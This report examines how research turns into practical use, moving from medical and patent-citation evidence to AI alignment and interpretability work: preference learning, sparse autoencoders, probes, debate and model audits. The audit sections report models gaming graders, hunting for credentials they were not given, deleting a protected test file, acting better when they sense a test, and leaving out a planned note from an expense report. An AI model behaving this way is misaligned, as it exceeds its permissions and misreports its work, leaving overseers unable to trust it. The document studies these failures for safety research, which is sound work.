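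Industry involvement in the original article was the strongest predictor of a clinical trial. When an author worked for a company, testing in humans came about eight times as fast (95% confidence interval, three to 19 times). A company might not have the same effect on any project it joined, since companies prefer findings that are already close to use.

### The 17-year average

People who work on research policy often state that research takes 17 years on average to reach medical practice. Morris and colleagues found three sources for this figure, each of which had measured something different:

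- Balas and Bohen added together the lengths of several stages, from original research to use in practice, which they took from separate studies. One of those studies had given a range of 6 to 13 years for its stage. When Morris and colleagues took account of that range, the total became 17 to 23 years.
- Grant, Green and Mason measured the time between the first and last of their four generations of papers on newborn care. The lag was 13 years for artificial surfactant, which helps premature babies breathe, 21 years for intravenous feeding, and 17 years for the other three advances.
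- Wratschko measured the time from the discovery of a drug to its sale. Morris and colleagues list a mean of 12 years for this study, with 17 years at the top of the range.

The agreement on 17 years is therefore largely a coincidence. The 23 papers in the review measured from different starting points to different end points, and only one estimate ended with the use of a treatment in practice. Morris and colleagues had particular trouble finding measurements of the stages that matter most to funders of basic research, which are the basic research itself and the time between it and the first work on a treatment.

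Individual cases can also differ greatly from the average. One of the reviewed studies, by Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues in 2008, traced treatments in highly cited medical research back to their first descriptions. The median gap was 24 years, but the middle half of the cases ranged from 14 to 44 years.

In *How long does biomedical research take*, Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015) tried to make measurements of this time more reliable. They collected nearly 200 possible milestones and reduced them to 11, from the date of a research proposal to the date a treatment became standard practice. They tested the list on seven treatments for heart disease and mental illness. Their scheme allows stages to overlap, because basic research on a treatment often continues after doctors have begun to use it.

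Even in the fastest cases, the lag between research and application depends on which research one counts. *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (2020) considers why a vaccine against COVID-19 might take 17 months instead of 17 years. Companies produced vaccines within a year of the first reports of the disease, but some of those vaccines relied on decades of research into messenger RNA.

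Time lags strongly affect estimates of value. Morris and colleagues describe a study of public and charitable spending on heart research in the UK, which estimated a return of 39% a year. Improvements in health accounted for 9 percentage points and benefits to the wider economy for the other 30. The health figure assumed a lag of 17 years. It rose to 13% with a lag of 10 years and fell to 6% with a lag of 25, because most funders value a benefit less if it comes later. At a discount rate of 3.5% a year, a benefit of £100 is worth £71 today if it arrives in 10 years, £56 if it arrives in 17, and £42 if it arrives in 25.

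Quick adoption also doesn't always mean that research has done good. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier study of heart attack treatments. Reviews of the evidence on clot-dissolving drugs took six years to result in a standard recommendation, while doctors gave many patients lidocaine preventively for 25 years without any evidence that it worked.

### Papers that patents cite

Tracing by hand is slow, so more recent studies use the reference lists of patents. A patent application has to identify earlier work on the same subject, including research papers, so that an examiner can decide whether the invention is new. Researchers can match millions of these references to papers by computer, without needing experts to choose the important ones.

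Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017), in "The Dual Frontier", traced citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million papers. A paper that a patent cites directly is at distance one. A paper cited by a distance-one paper, but not by the patent itself, is at distance two, and so on. Of the papers cited at least once, 80% were linked to a later patent by such a chain, and 61% of patents were linked to an earlier paper. The typical distance was two to four steps. Mathematics was further from patents than fields such as computer science.

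The 80% figure includes connections several citations long, which are weak evidence of influence. If only half of all citations reflected real influence, independently of one another, then only one in eight chains of three citations would reflect real influence at every step.

"The Applied Value of Public Investments in Biomedical Research" (Li, Azoulay and Sampat, 2017) examined 365,380 grants awarded between 1980 and 2007 by the US National Institutes of Health, the main public funder of American medical research. About 10% of the grants led directly to a patent, while 30% produced a paper that a patent later cited. A funder who counted only its own researchers' patents would therefore miss most of the grants linked to patents. Whether a grant was for basic or applied research made no systematic difference to its chance of producing a paper that a patent cited.

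*Technological impact of biomedical research* (Ke, 2020) found that patents cited a larger share of highly basic biomedical papers than of clinical ones. Ke studied 3.8 million papers from 1980 to 1999 and US patents granted up to 2012. He classified papers by the subject terms that librarians had assigned to them, counting those with only human terms as clinical and those with only cell or animal terms as highly basic. Patents cited 4.5% of the clinical papers, 13.8% of the highly basic papers, and 18.8% of the papers with both kinds of term, which was the highest share. The gap between clinical and highly basic papers remained after he compared papers from the same field and year and adjusted for differences such as journal prestige.

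These results may be compatible, because the 2017 study classified grants and Ke classified papers. A single grant can pay for both basic and clinical papers, which would make differences between grants harder to detect. NIH reviewers had also approved every grant in the 2017 study, whereas Ke included papers regardless of who paid for them.

Ke also measured novelty by checking whether a paper combined subject terms that no earlier paper had combined. Patents cited 14.0% of the most novel papers and 7.9% of those with no new combination. After adjustment, the most novel papers were 3.6 percentage points more likely to receive a patent citation. This is some evidence against funding only safe, conventional work. However, Ke adjusted partly for how many later papers cited each paper, which a funder can't know in advance.

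The advantage of basic papers may not hold outside medicine. In *Asymmetric Impact of Basic Scientists during Applied Shift*, Kaku, Bito and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rate about 45,000 abstracts by how applied they were, then trained a second model to extend the ratings to 62 million publications. In medicine, the share of papers cited by patents fell steadily as papers became more applied. In most other fields, the share was highest for moderately basic research and lower for purely basic or very applied work.

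### What a patent citation proves

When a patent cites a paper, it shows that an inventor, a lawyer or an examiner thought the paper relevant to the claimed invention. It doesn't show that the inventor learned anything from the paper, or that anyone used the invention. Ke describes a study in which Callaert and colleagues interviewed Belgian inventors about their patents. About half of the references to scientific papers were unimportant or only gave background, and 30% of the patents that had drawn inspiration from science cited no scientific papers.

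The measure is still informative for comparing large groups. Ke also reports that Roach and Cohen compared patents' citations with a survey of company laboratory managers. Citations to scientific papers matched the managers' accounts of how they used public research better than citations to other patents did.

Industries differ in how often they patent and in how often their patents cite science. *An analysis of the evolution of science-technology linkage in biomedicine* (Ke, 2019) examined more than a million American patents in chemistry and medicine. Among patents for drugs and medical devices, 46% cited at least one biomedical paper, compared with 10% of chemical patents. Most of the cited papers were basic research, but patents related to approved drugs also cited a lot of clinical research. A study of patents alone may therefore underestimate the research needed to turn an invention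 into a product doctors can use.

Patent citations are also distributed very unevenly. In Ke's 2020 study, about 41% of the papers with any patent citations had exactly one, while one paper had 2,739.

### What would have happened without the money

Even if an application drew on a funded paper, the funding may not have made a difference. Hindsight found that the Defense Department had directly funded more than 85% of the new science and technology in the weapons it studied, and the Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering concluded that the department could not rely on others to produce the knowledge it needed. But the figure doesn't show what would have happened if the department had paid for less. Companies or universities might have done some of the same work.

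The ideal test would give extra money to some areas of research at random and compare their results with those of other areas. In "Public R&D Investments and Private-Sector Patenting", Azoulay, Graff Zivin, Li and Sampat (2019) found that the NIH's funding rules create similar conditions. Its institutes mostly specialise in diseases, such as cancer or diabetes, but its review committees specialise in scientific topics. Each committee scores applications and ranks them against the others it has seen. Each institute then funds the applications in its own area in order of rank until its money runs out.

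An application about diabetes may thus miss out on a grant because its committee happened to receive several outstanding applications about cancer. An equally good one would have been funded if its committee had received weaker competing applications. Such accidents give some combinations of disease and scientific topic more funding than others for reasons that have little to do with their promise. Azoulay and colleagues used only this accidental variation in funding, so that they would not mistake the effect of an area's promise for the effect of money.

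An extra $10 million of NIH funding led to an estimated 2.7 additional patents by drug and biotechnology companies, or one patent for every $3.7 million. This increase is evidence that public funding did not fully crowd out private research in this field.

The estimate has limits even within medicine. It is based on grant applications near the funding cut-off, so it may not apply to the best applications or to a much larger budget. It also measures results in patents, which differ enormously in value.

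"The Returns to Government R&D" (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) provides the best recent estimate of the returns to government research for the economy as a whole. Fieldhouse and Mertens identified major changes in the research budgets of five large US agencies since the Second World War that were not a response to the state of the economy. They then tracked business productivity over the years after each change. Their results imply returns of 150% to 300% on non-defence research, which suggests that the government spends far too little on it. The range is wide because the number of large budget changes is limited and many other things affect productivity over such long periods.

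### What carries over to AI safety

The economy-wide and NIH results support Nelson and Arrow's general argument for public research by showing that it can raise private innovation and productivity. In the economy-wide estimate, the gains exceed the cost. But a funder can't learn from either result how much alignment or interpretability research will reduce the risk of harm.

Patents are a particularly poor measure of how widely AI safety research is applied, because researchers often publish their methods for anyone to use, and a company can adopt one without leaving any public record. If a project on understanding neural networks also makes it cheaper to train a more capable model, companies have a stronger reason to patent that part of the result than the part that makes models safer, so counting patents could even reward the wrong part of the work.

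Other records of how research is used may help. *Funding the Frontier* (Wang, Qian et al., 2025) links 7 million grants to papers, patents, 10.9 million policy documents and 800,000 clinical trials. Policy documents could show when a government relied on safety research, but they would miss what happens inside AI companies. Finding uses there requires tracing particular cases, which in AI safety has the same problem that successful cases are more likely to be selected.

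The evidence on time lags applies even less well to AI safety. A new drug must go through years of trials before approval, while an AI company can try a published technique on its next model within weeks, so the lag may be much shorter than in medicine. But delay can also do more harm. A heart drug that arrives ten years late still helps later patients, so its value falls gradually, as in the example of the £100 benefit. A method for controlling a dangerous AI system may be worth nothing if it arrives after the system has caused a catastrophe.

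The most broadly supported lesson is that basic research is more likely to be used when the researchers know what its potential users need. The Hindsight teams found this in weapons research, and it fits the faster testing of medical findings that had a company author. Kaku and colleagues' result for moderately basic research also fits. These findings don't prove that closer contact causes more use, but they give funders a reason to ask whether the people proposing an interpretability project have spoken to those who would run the resulting tool. This is harder for research on systems that don't exist yet, because they have no users to consult.

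The averages do not justify any single project. An average of 2.7 patents per $10 million could mean that every grant contributes a little, or that one grant in a hundred produces nearly all the patents. The forward tracing of 101 discoveries and the very uneven citation counts suggest that the second is closer to the truth. A funder can therefore have good reason to expect a high return from a large programme but almost no idea whether the next proposal will contribute to it.

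## What alignment and interpretability research has been used for so far

Patents reveal little about AI safety, so evidence of use has to come from papers, product announcements and system cards, the reports that AI companies publish with new models. "Use" can mean several things in these documents. Researchers may demonstrate a method in a paper, often on a toy problem or on a model they trained to misbehave. A company may apply it when auditing a model before release. Much more rarely, a result may change a release decision. A method can also become a routine part of how companies train or run their products, as learning from human preferences has.

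### Learning from human preferences

In June 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences". They wanted to train systems to pursue goals that people can recognise but can't write down as a formula. They showed a person two short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was closer to the desired behaviour. A separate network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a score *r* such that

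P(person prefers A to B) = e^*r*(A) / (e^*r*(A) + e^*r*(B))

If clip A scores two points more than clip B, for example, a person should prefer clip A about 88% of the time. The robot then learned by trial and error to earn high scores from the reward model. It learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

OpenAI was then a non-profit that depended on donations, and DeepMind belonged to Google's parent company. Coefficient Giving, under its old name, had recommended $30 million for OpenAI three months earlier. The money was general support over three years, so the paper can't simply be credited to the grant.

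The experiments used robots and video games. OpenAI's researchers extended the method to language models in 2019 and to writing summaries in 2020. InstructGPT, a set of models trained on people's rankings of different answers, became the default in OpenAI's paid service for developers in January 2022. People preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT followed in November 2022. The method therefore took four years and seven months to reach its first commercial use, and almost five and a half years to reach a chatbot for the general public.

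Companies still train models on human preferences, a method now known as reinforcement learning from human feedback. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, describes it as the main basis of current alignment. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that paid workers help improve the company's models by choosing between answers. But wide use doesn't show that the method solves the problem its inventors cared about. Naseem notes that it gives little insight into whether a model has adopted the intended values or only imitates good behaviour.

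Some company would probably have found a way to make chatbots follow instructions without the 2017 paper, because customers wanted them to. Statisticians had used the same formula since the 1950s, and other researchers had already trained robots on human preferences. In 2021 a team at Google taught a model to follow instructions using only worked examples. Anthropic and DeepMind had also built chatbots with human feedback by the end of 2022, but this is weak evidence that the idea would have emerged independently, because two of the paper's authors had co-founded Anthropic and others had worked at DeepMind. A reasonable guess is that the paper brought the method forward by a year or more, though that doesn't settle whether it also sped up AI in general.

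### Sparse autoencoders

A language model seems to represent more concepts than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping patterns, so a single neuron may respond to many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, smaller network that tries to separate these patterns. It turns a list of activations *h* into a much longer list *f*, most of whose entries are zero, and then tries to rebuild *h* from it:

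*f* = max(0, *W*₁*h* + *b*₁)

*ĥ* = *W*₂*f* + *b*₂

Training adjusts the weights *W* and *b* to minimise ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λΣ*f*ᵢ. The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises using many entries at once. Each entry of *f* is called a feature, and researchers work out what it stands for by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly.

Barez and colleagues trace this method to decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, which represent data as combinations of a few items from a large learned set. In 1996 Bruno Olshausen and David Field, then at Cornell University, applied sparse coding to photographs of nature to help explain the edge-detecting cells in the brain's visual cortex. The items it learned resembled those cells. This line of research later helped audit a chatbot, a use that nobody funding vision research in 1996 could have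 expected.

Two groups published sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for language models within weeks of each other in autumn 2023. One was at Anthropic, and the other was a small group with links to the non-profit EleutherAI and to MATS, the training programme that Coefficient Giving had helped to start. In May 2024 Anthropic used SAEs to extract millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team listed its two main goals as scaling SAEs to larger models and studying the basic science of SAEs.

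In a 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, using methods that included sparse autoencoders (SAEs). This was a demonstration, since the researchers had planted the problem themselves. Later audits examined real models. For example, Anthropic tried SAE features, among other interpretability methods, in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

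The best-documented use so far is the audit of Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card appeared in April 2026. Anthropic chose features that matched concepts such as deception, unsafe behaviour and gaming a test, and measured how strongly they responded to samples of the model's behaviour during training. It flagged a transcript if a feature's strongest response was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Another model sorted the flagged transcripts into groups and discarded uninteresting ones, such as those in which Mythos Preview was only reading about deception. People then reviewed the most worrying groups.

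In one flagged transcript, the model searched the computer's files for the scoring criteria for its task and found them. In another, a bug had left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. As it did so, a feature that Anthropic had labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" was active. Anthropic fixed some of the training problems this monitoring revealed. It never trained the model directly on the features, which might have taught the model to hide the signals.

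The same audit showed how hard features are to interpret. In one case, the model searched for passwords and other credentials it had not been given. When the researchers strengthened a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model searched less, often because it refused to continue. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, because the model did the task by ordinary means. An auditor therefore can't tell from a feature's label what will happen when the feature becomes stronger.

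SAEs also missed things. In one case, the model deleted a test file it had been told not to modify. Output from a tool that translates activations into sentences suggested that the model was thinking about how a grader would react, but Anthropic found no SAE feature for this and suspected that its SAEs were too small to have learned one. The translation tool can invent details, so researchers can't simply use one method to confirm the other.

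The near-simultaneous papers of 2023 suggest that SAEs for language models would have appeared at about the same time even if one of the two groups had not worked on them. They might not have appeared so soon if nobody had been worried about AI safety, because both groups had that motive and companies had no obvious product to build with SAEs.

### Google DeepMind's negative results

SAEs were hard to evaluate because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare them with. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test that avoided this problem by measuring whether SAEs helped with the practical task of detecting harmful requests. Some of these requests were disguised by jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

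The researchers expected sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to do well on unfamiliar requests, because a detector that relies on a few meaningful features should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in the training examples than one that uses all the activations. They trained the detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different datasets, with jailbreaks the detectors had not seen.

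| Detector | Familiar kinds of request | Unfamiliar kinds of request |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on all the activations | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect |
| One SAE feature | Failed to fit even the training examples | Much worse than the linear probe |
| About 20 SAE features | Performed well | Clearly worse than the linear probe |

Training the SAEs further on chatbot conversations closed only about half the gap. Smith and colleagues also found that linear probes did worse on unfamiliar requests when given the SAE's reconstructions instead of the original activations, which suggests that the reconstructions lacked relevant information.

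The SAEs did help the researchers notice that the harmful and harmless examples differed in irrelevant details, such as whether the text ended in a bracket. The researchers corrected the data before running the comparison, which may have helped the linear probes, since they could otherwise have learned to detect brackets. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods could detect such accidental patterns about as well as SAEs.

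Smith and colleagues based their assessment of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on their own experiment and on other groups' negative results on removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour. They also argued that a major advance should have produced convincing uses more easily. The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in it, but kept SAEs as a tool for investigating puzzling behaviour.

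Later evidence is mixed. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested SAEs on artificial data whose true features they knew, and the SAEs recovered only 9% of those features. Yet Anthropic's audit of Mythos Preview, a year after DeepMind's decision, used SAEs to find real problems. The two results may be compatible. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, describes SAEs as good at suggesting explanations that researchers had not thought of, but worse than simple methods at detecting a concept they can already name. However, Anthropic's monitoring did start from concepts its researchers could name, and Anthropic did not report how linear probes would have performed on the same transcripts.

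### Probes

According to Barez and colleagues, studies from 2015 onwards popularized probes for studying a network's activations, and this work flourished between 2016 and 2019. Many of the researchers were linguists and computer scientists who wanted to know whether a network represented grammar or sentence length. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal introduced the term "linear classifier probes" in October 2016. They wanted to understand what each layer of a network contributes and did not present the method as a safety tool.

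Safety researchers adopted probes later. Naseem cites a 2023 study in which Azaria and Mitchell used them to detect when a language model produced false statements. Probes detect correlations, not causes, but this matters less for monitoring a model than for explaining how it works. A probe that reliably detects harmful requests is useful even if it relies on information the model doesn't use, provided it still works on new requests.

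Probes are attractive for monitoring because they take little compute. The model being monitored has already computed the activations, so a probe on a layer with 5,000 activations needs only about 5,000 multiplications for each piece of text it checks, while a separate monitoring model with a billion parameters would need around a billion. Smith and colleagues were surprised by how well probes worked, and predicted many practical uses for them in monitoring that takes little compute.

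Ten months later, in January 2026, János Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind published "Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini". Several of them had also worked on the SAE study. The team reported that its new work had informed the deployment of probes against misuse in public versions of Gemini. In tests on requests related to cyberattacks, existing probes often failed when the conversation was much longer than their training examples, so the team designed new ones. It got the best balance of accuracy and cost by combining probes with a language model that also judged the requests. The following month, Anthropic announced new probes for detecting cyber misuse when it released Claude Opus 4.6.

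Probes were deployed in Gemini a little over nine years after the paper that named them, and about three years after the first attempts to detect false statements in language models. Companies would probably have adopted probes anyway, since the technique is simple, they need cheap ways to detect misuse, and they have full access to their own models' activations. Research on probes probably mattered more for showing where they fail than for getting them adopted.

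These deployed probes are meant to detect people misusing a model. They are easier to test than probes for a model deceiving its developer, because a company can write or collect thousands of harmful requests but has few natural examples of a model hiding its aims. Success at detecting misuse is therefore only indirect evidence that a probe for sabotage would work.

### AI safety via debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in May 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems with more knowledge than their judges. Two copies of a system argue for different answers to a question, and a person decides which copy was more truthful and useful. The researchers hoped that, with good enough debaters, defending a lie would be harder than exposing one.

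Debate could help because a judge doesn't have to check the whole argument. Suppose a claim depends on two smaller claims, each of those depends on two more, and so on for 20 levels, which leaves about a million claims at the bottom. In a debate, the opponent picks the claim it thinks is false at each level, so the judge has to follow only 20 steps. Irving and colleagues showed in theory that a judge with limited time could answer the class of questions called PSPACE with the help of perfect debaters, compared with the class called NP by checking a written proof. Most researchers believe PSPACE is larger than NP.

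"AI safety via debate" reported a toy experiment in which the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random from the digit, and 88.9% of the time when two debaters with different answers took turns choosing them.

Experiments with people then revealed a problem that Beth Barnes and Christiano described in 2020 as "obfuscated arguments". A dishonest debater can break a false claim into so many plausible steps that an honest opponent knows there is an error but can't find it. Later studies with language models were more encouraging in some settings. Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two models debate questions about a story that the judge had not read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Also in 2024, Zachary Kenton and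 colleagues at Google DeepMind found that debate helped less consistently when the judge could see the same information as the debaters.

OpenAI paid for the original work on debate, and Google DeepMind, universities and UK AISI have since supported more. In 2025 Irving, by then at UK AISI, and several colleagues published a sketch of how a developer might use debate to argue that an AI system is safe. More than eight years after the first paper, no company is publicly known to have used debate to train a released model or to decide whether to release one. The most similar practical work may be OpenAI's CriticGPT, a 2024 model that pointed out errors in code to the people who judged ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI said it was beginning to bring such models into its process for collecting human feedback. But asking a model for criticism is an obvious idea, so it is hard to say how much the debate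 paper contributed.

Without people worried about AI safety, research on debate would probably have moved much more slowly. Related ideas existed in computer science and economics, but companies had little commercial reason to develop a way to supervise systems that did not yet exist. Debate therefore fits the economic case for a grant better than preference learning does, although debate has been used far less.

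### Audits and release decisions

Nanda considers Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 a good example of useful interpretability, and it needed very little of the field's more ambitious work. Anthropic found almost no misaligned behaviour, but the model had often recognised that it was being tested. The researchers recorded its activations on prompts that described a test and on prompts that described a real user, then subtracted the difference from its activations as it ran. This seemed to make the model less likely to recognise a test, so the researchers could check whether it still behaved well.

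Anthropic did something similar with Mythos Preview. When it suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, misaligned behaviour increased moderately, although it stayed below the rate in two earlier, unaltered models. Anthropic also subtracted unrelated directions to check that the interference itself was not causing the increase. From these results, Anthropic learned that the ordinary tests had made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was.

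The tools used in such audits change quickly. In July 2026 Gurnee and colleagues published *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which introduced the Jacobian lens. The lens estimates which words a set of activations makes a model more likely to produce, now or later. For each layer, the researchers calculated the average effect of a small change in the activations *h* on the activations in the final layer:

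*J* = average of ∂*h*(final) / ∂*h*

*J* is an average over 1,000 prompts, meant to capture the model's general tendencies rather than the details of one conversation. Multiplying *J* by a new set of activations and then applying the model's usual last step for choosing words gives a ranked list of words.

In a model trained to write malicious code, the list included "secretly" and "trick". In some alignment tests it included "fake" and "fictional", and the researchers found that removing these representations could bring out hidden harmful behaviour. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) presented the work to a wider audience on 6 July. These results are demonstrations in a paper, although some used Anthropic's commercial models. The basic version of the lens can find only concepts that correspond to a single word or piece of a word in the model's vocabulary.

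When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 later that month, its published analysis of the model's internal workings relied on another new tool, the natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in sentences. A second AI system compared these descriptions with the model's stated reasoning in transcripts that other monitors had flagged, looking for differences. In one transcript, the model was checking expenses and found that two overlapping rules would count the same receipt twice. Its visible reasoning included a plan to report both charges and note the overlap. The tool's descriptions included the idea that a grader probably wouldn't care, and the final report contained the doubled charge without the note. Anthropic ran much of this analysis on an earlier version of the model, so it is imperfect evidence about the version customers received.

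None of these findings is publicly known to have changed a release decision. Anthropic took the unusual step of initially withholding Mythos Preview from general release, but *Claude Mythos*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, explains that it did so because the model could find and exploit security flaws in widely used software. Anthropic could see that ability without understanding the model's internal workings. For Opus 5, Anthropic judged the overall alignment risk to be very low and presented the analysis of internal workings as a check on whether its behavioural tests were reliable. The analysis may have made the company more confident in a release it would have approved anyway. Anthropic also released Mythos 5, in June 2026, despite reporting evidence from interpretability that the model sometimes knew it was breaking rules as it did so.

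The system cards show that audits have led to changes in training, which is a practical use but a more modest one than stopping a model's release. They can't show that an interpretability result has never stopped a release, because companies choose what to publish and such a case might leave no public trace.

### How long it took

| Research line | Starting point | Most practical documented use | Time lag | Would it have happened anyway? |
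|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences | Paper on robots and games, 2017 | Training of commercial chatbots | 4 years 7 months | Probably, but later |
| Sparse autoencoders | First papers on language models, 2023 | Audit that led to fixes in training | About 2½ years | Probably, but later without safety researchers |
| Probes | Paper that named them, 2016 | Monitoring of Gemini for misuse | 9 years 3 months | Very probably |
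| Debate | Proposal, 2018 | Experiments only | Over 8 years so far | Probably much more slowly |

Three of these lags are shorter than the 17 years often quoted for medicine, and debate has not reached practical use. The lags are shorter partly because this research doesn't go through clinical trials. But an audit is also an earlier end point than general use of a treatment, and is closer to a doctor trying a new diagnostic test on a few patients.

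The measured lag depends even more on the starting point. SAEs took about two and a half years to reach a major audit counting from the language-model papers of 2023, but 30 years counting from Olshausen and Field. The longer figure exceeds the median of 24 years that Contopoulos-Ioannidis and colleagues found for treatments in highly cited medical research. The 30-year lag is the relevant one for a funder of basic neuroscience, but a funder of AI safety in 2023 could take the existence of sparse coding as given.

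Averages of this kind also leave out research that nobody has used. A study of the lag between discovery and application would not include debate until somebody applied it. If a company adopted debate in 2030, its 12-year lag would raise the average. An average calculated today is therefore likely to be too low for the field as a whole.

The people who developed these methods often worked for the companies that used them. OpenAI's researchers developed InstructGPT, Anthropic's researchers audited Anthropic's models, and members of the DeepMind team that found probes effective helped prepare them for Gemini. Similarly, medical discoveries with an author from industry were tested faster. Both patterns may reflect companies' preference for work that is already close to use.

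### Why four cases can't give a success rate

Three of the four research lines have reached practical use, but these four can't be used to estimate the success rate of alignment research as a whole. Preference learning, SAEs and probes are well known largely because people use them, and debate is an example of a line with limited use. A different choice of four could have given any rate from zero to 100%.

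A fairer sample would start from a list made before the results were known, such as the one in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by Dario Amodei and colleagues. It named five problems: avoiding harmful side effects, preventing systems from gaming their rewards, supervising them when human feedback is expensive, exploring safely, and handling unfamiliar situations. Preference learning mainly addresses the supervision problem. Researchers also developed several mathematical measures of side effects, which have no well-known use in today's chatbots. Even this list favours problems that prominent researchers already thought promising.

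A better list would contain every alignment and interpretability grant from a set period, say 2016 to 2020, and comparable projects inside companies. A list based on grants instead of papers would include projects that failed and published nothing. The evaluators would draw projects at random, decide in advance what counts as use, and follow all of them to the same date. They would also need company records to find techniques adopted privately. Projects still unused on that date would count as not yet used, since some may be used later.

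The sample would have to be large. If three of 100 randomly chosen projects had led to practical use, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all such projects would run from about 0.6% to 8.5%. The evaluators would also have to record what each project cost and how much its use mattered.

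## Arguing from a research project to a future use

A funder who can't estimate a success rate from past projects can ask applicants for a theory of change, a stated chain of steps from the research to a reduction in harm. The term comes from the evaluation of social programmes, where a charity might claim that training leads to jobs and that jobs reduce poverty. Writing the steps down lets people argue about a particular step instead of the whole plan, though the steps may still be false.

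### A chain for mechanistic interpretability

One of the main hopes for mechanistic interpretability is that auditors could use it to check a model for hidden aims before a company releases it. Six steps have to succeed for a grant to reduce harm this way. The probabilities in the table are illustrative, and each is conditional on the earlier steps succeeding.

| Step | Probability | Chance of getting this far |
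|---|---|---|
| Researchers find a method that accurately explains parts of a network's behaviour | 60% | 60% |
| The method works on the largest models at a cost companies will accept | 50% | 30% |
| It reveals hidden aims that cheaper tests miss | 40% | 12% |
| It is ready before dangerous models are in wide use | 50% | 6% |
| Companies use it in their audits | 60% | 3.6% |
| A company that gets an alarming result fixes the model or holds it back | 50% | 1.8% |

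No single step looks hopeless, yet the whole chain has less than one chance in 50 of succeeding. The result also depends heavily on the probability assigned to each step. Six steps at 80% each would give 26%, while six at 50% would give 1.6%, and few people could say confidently whether the second step should be 50% or 80%.

People can easily make the product too small. A company that has already paid for an audit is more likely than a typical company to act on the result, so the last probability should be higher than the probability that a typical company would delay a release. A sceptic can also make almost any plan look hopeless by dividing it into more steps without raising the probability of each. If the second step has a 50% chance and someone splits it into "works on the largest models" and "costs little enough", each part needs a probability of about 71% to keep the product the same.

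The first step is hard to confirm even for tiny networks. Barez and colleagues describe three studies of small networks trained on group operations, a family of mathematical operations that includes clock-style addition. One team explained the networks' algorithm in 2023, a second argued in 2024 that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete. The third step is hard because an audit may cover only part of a model's computations. Finding no deception in 30% of them is little evidence about the other 70%.

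### Several routes to a benefit

Interpretability could also reduce harm without a successful audit for hidden aims. If the routes are independent and have probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, the chance that at least one succeeds is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *p*ₙ)

The next table adds four routes, again with illustrative numbers. The third column gives the chance that no cheaper method would have done the same job. This is 100% for the audit because the chain already includes the condition that the method finds something cheaper tests miss.

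| Route | Chance of success | Chance that no cheaper method would have done it | Chance of making a difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit for hidden aims | 1.8% | 100% | 1.8% |
| Monitoring models in use | 10% | 20% | 2% |
| Finding faults in training | 8% | 50% | 4% |
| Explaining a suspicious incident | 6% | 50% | 3% |
| Helping other safety researchers | 5% | 40% | 2% |
| **At least one of these** | **27%** | | **12%** |

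Adding four modest routes raises the chance of success from under 2% to 27%. The routes are not independent, since a failure to explain networks accurately would damage several of them. If all five depended on the first step of the chain, which has a 60% probability, the 27% would fall to 25%. Comparison with cheaper methods has a much larger effect, cutting the total to 12%. Much of the dispute about interpretability has been over the numbers in that third column.

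### From a list of reasons to a dispute

Neel Nanda's "A Longlist of Theories of Impact for Interpretability" (2022) had 20 entries, including better prediction of future systems and auditing for deception. In one entry, Nanda asked whether the field needed a theory of impact at all, since it was hard to imagine a world in which understanding AI systems didn't help.

In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie of the French Center for AI Safety rejected most of the list. He argued that whatever people want to do with interpretability, they could probably do better without it. He also thought it was a mistake to pursue so many objectives through one kind of research, and preferred to work on each objective directly. This is a serious objection to the argument that interpretability is worth funding because it could be useful in many ways, because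 a method that is third best for 20 purposes may never be the right choice for any of them.

Segerie was especially doubtful about auditing for deception. In *Charbel Raphael and Lucius discuss interpretability*, he debated this with Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Apollo Research, starting from the claim that such audits were infeasible. One argument for that claim is that a network could hide deception as thoroughly as a good cipher hides a message. Vaintrob (2025), in *Against blanket arguments against interpretability*, accepts that such networks can exist but doubts that ordinary training produces them, because networks can learn only a special class of algorithms, which are less like ciphers.

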